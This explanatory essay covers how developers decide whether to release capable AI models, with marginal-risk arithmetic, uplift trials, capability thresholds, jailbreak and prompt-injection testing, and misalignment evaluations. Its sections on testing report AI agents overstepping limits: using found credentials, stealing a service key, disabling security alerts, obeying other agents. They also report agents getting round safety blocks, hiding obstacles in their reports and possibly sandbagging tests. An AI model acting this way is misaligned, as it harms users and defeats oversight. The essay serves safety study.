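# Deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold capable AI models with known safety flaws

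## What has to be decided, and the options

A company that trains an AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. The decision is hard when the model is very useful, could help someone do serious harm, and has weaknesses its developer knows about. The options range from ending the project to publishing the model for anyone to download.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced such a decision in November 2026 with a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. In its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards), OpenAI placed the model at "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is one of the company's capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. In the card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reported faults in the model. It had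 become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses. The model was also more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work. OpenAI still released the model, with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet.

OpenAI could not have known for certain from any test whether that was right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because a developer has to prepare for severe harm before it has clear evidence that its models can cause it. It is reassuring if a company's own testers fail to do harm with a model, but a determined criminal may try much harder.

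The developer also can't simply remove the dangerous abilities, because the most worrying ones are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Software security is the clearest example. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, in 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Finding such a flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Once it is found, OpenBSD's maintainers can use it to write a repair, and an attacker can use it to crash every machine whose owner hasn't yet installed that repair.

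Persuasion works in much the same way. To persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children, a health department has to work out what worries each parent, answer that worry in a tone the parent trusts, and ask for one easy next step. A fraudster who wants a pensioner to move her savings does the same. The messages may differ only in whether they are true and whom they benefit, so a model that can write one can write the other. Shah and colleagues note that researchers have not yet found a good way to remove a dangerous ability from a model, and that removing it might spoil too many of the model's good uses.

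### Two kinds of safety flaw

A safety flaw is a known weakness of a model, and the term covers two very different problems that can both lead to harm.

One kind of safety flaw is weak safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, such as a refusal that the developer trained into the model, a check on who holds an account, or a classifier, which is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When a jailbreak works, the model is doing what its user asked, and the danger comes from what the user wants to do.

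The other is misalignment, in which the model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. Suppose an accountant asks an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, e-mail or code) to reconcile two sets of books. The agent lacks permission to open one file, finds a colleague's password in an old e-mail, and logs in with it. The accountant asked for nothing improper. Shah and colleagues distinguish such cases from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its action will do harm. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

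The difference matters for release because a remedy for one flaw may not help with the other. To reduce misuse, a developer can strengthen refusals, monitor for suspicious requests, and limit access to people it has vetted. Vetting would not help the accountant, who would pass every identity check and still have a break-in to deal with. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend better supervision during training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can reach. Keeping a misaligned model inside the company does not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other companies' online platforms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

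Work on one flaw can even make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making models follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want terrible things. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Their argument is about risks from future AI with general human-like intelligence and does not rest on a count of actual harms. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any single score for how "safe" a model is. The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues raise a scenario in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help steal a copy of itself.

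### The options

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that their developers can show are safe. It rejects the common framing of release as a choice between "open" and "closed". A developer can choose among the following options, listed in order of openness.

1. Stop development: nobody gets access, and the developer can take the work up again whenever it likes.
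2. Internal deployment only: the company's own staff and systems use the model, and the company can switch it off at any time.
3. Named partners: organisations that the developer has picked get access, and the developer can end it by closing their accounts.
4. Verified users: anyone who passes a check of identity or purpose gets access, and the developer can take it back from one user or from all of them.
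5. The general public with some functions blocked: everyone can use the model except for its most dangerous abilities, and the developer can tighten the blocks or withdraw the service later.
6. The general public in full: everyone can use everything the model does, through the developer's own servers, and the developer can still shut the service down, at the price of many angry customers.
7. Open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and alter it, and nobody can undo the step.

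Restricted access can mean giving the model only to named partners, only to verified users, or to the public with some functions blocked. A developer may also plan a staged release, which opens access in steps, with a check before each.

The biggest change comes with the last option, releasing the model's weights. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy the files indefinitely and can train the safeguards away with little effort or cost. Under every other option, the developer can still cut off access. But if a user has already sent fraudulent messages or broken into a hospital's computer systems, closing the account doesn't undo the harm.

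The switch also depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it on a hosted service and planning to release the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, before the planned release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Every option short of open weights therefore relies on the developer's security.

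### The GPT-2 decision of 2019

The best-documented early attempt at staged release involved GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model, which is weak by today's standards, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. AI researchers usually published such models, but OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, along with the training data and code.

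OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI had no case of anyone using GPT-2 in these ways. It based its fear on how fluent the samples were and on what propagandists were already doing with cruder tools. It withheld the full model but wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

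In May OpenAI, which had refused to release the larger versions of GPT-2, began releasing them in stages. It released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It judged the new version riskier than the smallest one but noted that many groups could already train something similar. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August. By then, OpenAI reported, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

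By the end of August, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had rebuilt the full-size GPT-2 and put their weights online, which made withholding the original largely moot. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they did it with computing that would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

OpenAI released its own full GPT-2 model in November, partly because it seemed to add little to what was already public. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already released. OpenAI also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had so far seen "no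 strong evidence" of actual misuse.

The lack of visible harm suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, since a replica had been available for over two months. But some harm may have gone unnoticed, because spam is hard to trace to a model when detectors miss one text in twenty, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. It is even harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019.

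Critics had objected before the results came in. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers at first reacted mostly negatively, and that many said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was courting the press. Hugh Zhang made the fuller case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient. He argued that society has to lock up destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as Photoshop did, and that secrecy slows that learning. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous, but he later added a correction saying that he had looked at the wrong set of samples and that the raw output was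 much closer to OpenAI's showpieces than he had thought. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that Photoshop was a poor guide because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Vanya Cohen, one of the two students at Brown, argued that withholding models like GPT-2 hampered defenders more than imitators, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. Others gave OpenAI partial credit in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), including Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but might be valuable as a precedent.

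Huyen's point about copying seems the strongest of these. Withholding a model only gains time until somebody else builds it, which took about six months for GPT-2. The value of that time depends on how people use it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unfavorable report. Most of the industry instead tested its models, added safeguards and then released them, as The Decoder describes.

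The question came up again in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found the OpenBSD flaw, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", in the company's words, quoted by Bloomberg. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

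### The order of the decision

A developer has to begin by estimating how much harm the model could do, because a jailbreak matters little if the model cannot do serious harm. The estimate should cover marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. One way to estimate this is to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task when a model helps. Next, the developer has to assess the model's flaws by measuring how much effort it takes to break the safeguards and how often the model acts without authorization. Persuasion needs separate tests because the outcome is a change in what somebody believes or does. The use of agents to run frauds and influence campaigns from start to finish also needs its own tests.

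The developer can use those measurements to compare its options, which are to open the model to some users or with some functions, withhold or withdraw it, or publish its weights. It then has to weigh the expected harm of each option against the benefits that would be lost by restricting access. If it decides to release the model, it may explain why in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's own commitments and the law may rule out some options regardless of how the harms and benefits compare, and several proposals now before governments would rule out more.

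## Measuring what a model adds to the danger of misuse

Criminals broke into hospital computers long before language models existed, so it would be wrong to blame a new model for every break-in that follows its release. What matters for the decision is marginal risk, the part of the harm that would not have happened otherwise. In safety engineering, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Marginal risk applies the same idea to the difference a release makes:

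*marginal risk = (probability of the harm with the release − probability without it) × size of the harm*

Suppose a developer estimates a 4% chance that attackers will shut down a region's hospitals next year if it withholds a model, and a 5% chance if it releases the model. Such an attack would cost $200 million. The marginal risk of release is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, and the other $8 million of expected damage exists either way. If the model would also raise the cost of an attack to $300 million, the developer has to multiply each probability by its own cost before subtracting, which gives $15 million minus $8 million, or $7 million. The marginal risk can be negative if hospitals use the model to repair their systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

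### The choice of baseline

The probability without the release is the baseline, and it depends on what attackers could use instead. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, the baseline in the hospital example might be 4.9%, and the marginal risk shrinks from $2 million to $200,000. If attackers would otherwise have only search engines, the baseline might be 2%, and the marginal risk of the same model grows to $6 million. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker, since a gang that can hire an expert hacker gains less from a model than a teenager who can't.

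Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, showed how researchers can reach opposite conclusions when they leave the baseline unstated. An openly published model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming until one notices that the same information is already on the internet. To make such disputes easier to settle, they adapted a method from computer security and proposed six steps. One of their own examples was the use of openly published models to search software for flaws:

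1. Identify the threat: say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here it could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
2. Describe the existing risk: attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences: software makers could run the same tools, and many paid outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search with an open model.
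5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk: defenders could use models too, and they had better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions: the analysis holds only if defenders keep their lead in tools and actually use them.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. The same steps led to the opposite answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary phone, and defences looked weak. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against their list and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but none could show on its own that open models had added to the danger. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management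 Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was available before.

The low estimate for software flaws also shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that by December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was advising organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. British officials also think open-weight models may match the best current models at hacking in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Once somebody publishes such a model, a company prevents less harm by withholding its own, so the withheld model's marginal risk falls even though the model is the same.

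The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increments can add up. Suppose several companies release a total of ten models, one after another, and each model raises the yearly chance of a hospital attack by half a percentage point. Each developer compares its model with the one before and truthfully reports a small marginal risk. After all ten releases, the chance of an attack has risen from 2% to 7% without anyone deciding to accept that increase.

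One way to measure the danger a model adds is to compare it with a fixed baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes two examples. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, if ten models each add a small amount of danger, the tenth is assessed together with the previous nine. But this doesn't measure how much harm a company would prevent by withholding its own model, because the other nine would still be available. A developer therefore needs to compare its model with a fixed baseline to see how much the danger has grown, and with the models already available to see what its own decision would change.

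### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Such tests cost little, and a developer can rerun them on every new version. They measure what a model knows, but experts usually write the questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

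In a task simulation, testers give the model tools and a goal in an artificial environment and record how far it gets on its own. This suits hacking especially well because the whole attack takes place on computers. But the tests become too easy as models improve. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 outside assessment of an OpenAI model, the model scored 100% on a group of simulated network attacks on which its predecessor had already scored 94%, so those tests couldn't measure how much further it could go.

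A randomised uplift trial comes closest to measuring marginal risk. Researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without a model, so that the two groups are otherwise alike, and compare how many succeed. If the group without the model has only the internet, the trial measures what AI in general adds. To measure what a new model adds beyond last year's, researchers would have to give last year's model to the comparison group. Trials are slow, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear.

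None of these tests produces the probabilities in the formula. An uplift trial can show that a model makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but the developer still has to estimate how many people would try, and whether having the model would lead more people to try.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A test with the safeguards off measures what an attacker could get after breaking them or stealing the model, while a test with them on measures what an attacker could get from the product as sold. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure measures how well the model resists jailbreaks, but not how much damage its answers to the other 8.5% could do. A developer needs both kinds of test for a model on its own servers. For a model with open weights,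 the test without safeguards is the one that matters, because users can train the safeguards away.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 people access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without any AI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

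The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group's successes tended to come sooner. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

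Only nine people finished, so the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data were consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a bit more than a doubling, though help was more likely than hindrance.

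How much that range matters depends on the rest of the calculation. Suppose ten groups try to make a weapon, each with a 1% chance of success, giving about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If the ratio from the trial applied to the whole project, the central estimate would raise that chance to 13%, and the two ends of the interval would put it at 7% and 23%. A developer might accept a 7% chance without much thought but refuse to release a model if the chance were 23%.

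The trial therefore suggests that models from mid-2025 didn't turn many beginners into competent virus builders within eight weeks, and that an average benefit much above 2.6 times per task is unlikely. It doesn't show how much the same models would have helped a trained biologist. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

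The models in the trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026, which further limits the conclusion. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which held the participants back in the assembly task, and a better model might not make those errors. It's also possible that beginners didn't know how to get the best out of the tools, and people are getting more practice with AI. In the trial, those who used it more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer therefore can't use this result to show that a new model is harmless.

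A second trial shows how much the kind of task matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems that people solve on a screen. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer roughly fourfold (interval 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect). Much of the difference between the two trials probably comes from the manual work in the first, which people find hard to learn from text. A developer that tested only on a screen would probably overestimate how much its model helps a beginner in a laboratory. But its estimate might still be right for someone who already has the manual skills and lacks only the knowledge.

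### Simulated attacks on a company network

Hacking involves no such manual work, and the results there have changed much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the old OpenBSD flaw, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. The later version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had completed it.

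AISI had planted a route for the attacker in the 32-step network. It then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route, and it expected no model released in 2026 to get through. AISI published the results in December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts took about 15 hours or less, at a typical cost of $168.

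The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful part for a release decision because it uses an existing model as the baseline. On this task, the older model added nothing and the newer ones were enough by themselves, a gap too large to be explained by luck.

It's much harder to say what the result means for a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and an error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. On the other hand, the models might have done even better with a larger budget or a skilled person guiding them. AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

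A real attacker would have to get past the safeguards, find a way into the network, and then evade any security team or finish before it could respond. The probability of harm is therefore lower than the success rate in the simulation, but nobody has measured by how much. In the hospital example, the developer could be confident that the 5% should go up and still have little idea how far.

### How results become thresholds

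Because the probabilities are so uncertain, developers usually rely on capability thresholds they set in advance rather than wait for a full calculation of marginal risk. Nine of the twelve company policies METR compared contain such thresholds, mostly for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's policy also covers harmful manipulation.

OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no precedent. Anthropic's policy, in the version in force in December 2025, had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The exact wording matters because it determines which tests count:

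| Threshold | What the model can do | What the policy then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
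| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The safeguards that the policy assigns to this level |
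| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons | The safeguards that the policy assigns to this level |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has strong defences.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's actions throughout training and testing. OpenAI acted before it had proof, which is sensible when tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

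OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. By then, experts working with the model had seen it find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Irregular agreed that the model could endanger real systems but found that it had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. According to AISI, Zero Energy was also a hardened network, and the same model got through it every time. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed measure and a network with no human defenders is easier to attack than one with a good security team. A threshold that depends on the word "hardened" therefore leaves OpenAI a lot of room for judgement.

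OpenAI kept the Critical rating in cybersecurity for GPT-6.2 Astra and rated the model High in biology and chemistry. It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had released a model at that level. The biology rating shows how difficult it can be to place a model between two thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical. According to thezvi, scores on the High tests were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's, while scores on the Critical tests were slightly higher. Two outside groups also reported different results. Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

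The blogger suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse than it could have. This is his own inference, but if he is right, the scores are too low and the model may be closer to Critical than it appears. OpenAI has begun to prepare for that level by working out four scenarios of biological misuse in more detail.

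## Measuring the safety flaws

A model's dangerous abilities do less harm if its safeguards hold and it does only what people have authorised. Testers have to check these two conditions separately. They attack the model to test its safeguards, and look for misalignment by giving it legitimate work and an opportunity to misbehave.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

The simplest measure is a success rate, the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks that get a harmful answer. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had AI models write attacks covering biology, violence and hacking. Half of each set came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't score well just because it had been trained against that attacker. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the product should be harder to jailbreak.

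A fixed set of prompts can exaggerate progress. The attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. A real attacker also reads each refusal and tries something else. OpenAI therefore ran another test in which the attackers had a set number of attempts and could adapt during a conversation. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. This comes closer to measuring the effort an attack takes, because testers can see how quickly the score falls as they allow more attempts.

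The effort needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is trying. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. A less persistent team would have reported that the product was secure. A claim that nobody has broken a safeguard therefore means little unless the developer also reports who tried, for how long and with what access.

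Testers also need to know whether a jailbreak is universal, meaning that it works across many harmful requests rather than just one. Anyone can copy a universal jailbreak once somebody posts it online. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An average success rate hides this danger, because a model might resist 999 attacks out of 1,000, but anyone who finds the remaining one could use it to get answers on every forbidden subject.

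A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all these tests, so developers also have to count refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both measures. Resistance to jailbreaks can fall from one version to the next, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, so it makes sense to rerun old jailbreaks on every new model.

### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

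Suppose a jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts fails every time with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is the rest:

*1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%*

If each attempt to bypass a model's safeguards has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If the developer cuts the rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who uses a program to send 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance.

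Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a bad idea succeeds less often. The company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that an agent will read. OpenAI reported an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario against GPT-6 Astra, and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

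If the attempts were independent, an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% for each attempt and about 45% over 100. But these figures are averages across scenarios, and further attempts would add much less if a few scenarios were easy to attack and the rest nearly impossible. Developers should therefore publish results for several numbers of attempts, as Gray Swan did for 1, 10 and 15.

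A low attack success rate per attempt is still valuable if something limits the number of attempts. Suppose a developer closes an account after five suspicious requests. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt then has about a 5% chance per account, and would need about 20 accounts on average. Releasing the model's weights openly removes this protection, because the developer can't monitor or limit attempts on copies that other people run.

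### What testers look for in misalignment

In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended), OpenAI listed what it had tested in the GPT-6.2 models. It tested whether they bypass restrictions, attack systems outside their task, or hide obstacles that kept them from finishing. It also looked for improper actions, such as destroying data, exposing private information or exceeding permissions. Finally, it tested whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents and whether the models follow OpenAI's written rules of behaviour.

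The GPT-6 Astra card shows what such tests look like in practice:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has just blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying the command or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access error or a policy warning | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has an easier, forbidden target nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
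| Office work with e-mail, browsing and sales software | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Other agents have left improper instructions on a message board | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI chose situations likely to provoke failures and left out some of the product's usual protections, so the rates don't predict how often a customer would see a problem. The office test, for example, didn't include the written policy on when to ask for approval that customers' agents normally have. With that policy, unauthorised purchases fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

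Using GPT-5.6 as the baseline also makes the newer model look better. OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-5.6 that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, so some of the later improvement may only have reversed that decline. Progress also doesn't continue automatically, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. thezvi considers even that a step backwards, because he expects the challenge to grow and such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

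### Fixed tests, observation and adversarial search

Fixed tests, one of three methods OpenAI uses to look for misalignment, give every model the same tasks. This makes models easy to compare and shows whether an old problem has come back, but the tests only cover failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that misbehaved in new ways once a limited number of staff began using it. The company's tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, improved the training, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

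Observing a model in use can catch such surprises. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for that in advance. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. When a safeguard blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next. How an agent behaves with OpenAI's researchers may also be a poor guide to how it behaves with an accountant or a shopkeeper.

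Developers can compare models by replaying real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there. Another model simulated the responses of the software they used. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one of the 34, a user had asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

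That is a large improvement that chance alone would rarely produce. At the new rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. For example, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra more often for searching for passwords and keys.

Developers use adversarial search to find failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings are good evidence that a failure can happen, but the auditor's success rate doesn't measure how often it will happen in ordinary use, because the auditor seeks out the unusual conditions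 that cause trouble. An auditor that finds nothing may have searched in the wrong places. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests that it can use to compare later models.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent runs would be 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.3%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three:

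*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs without a failure*

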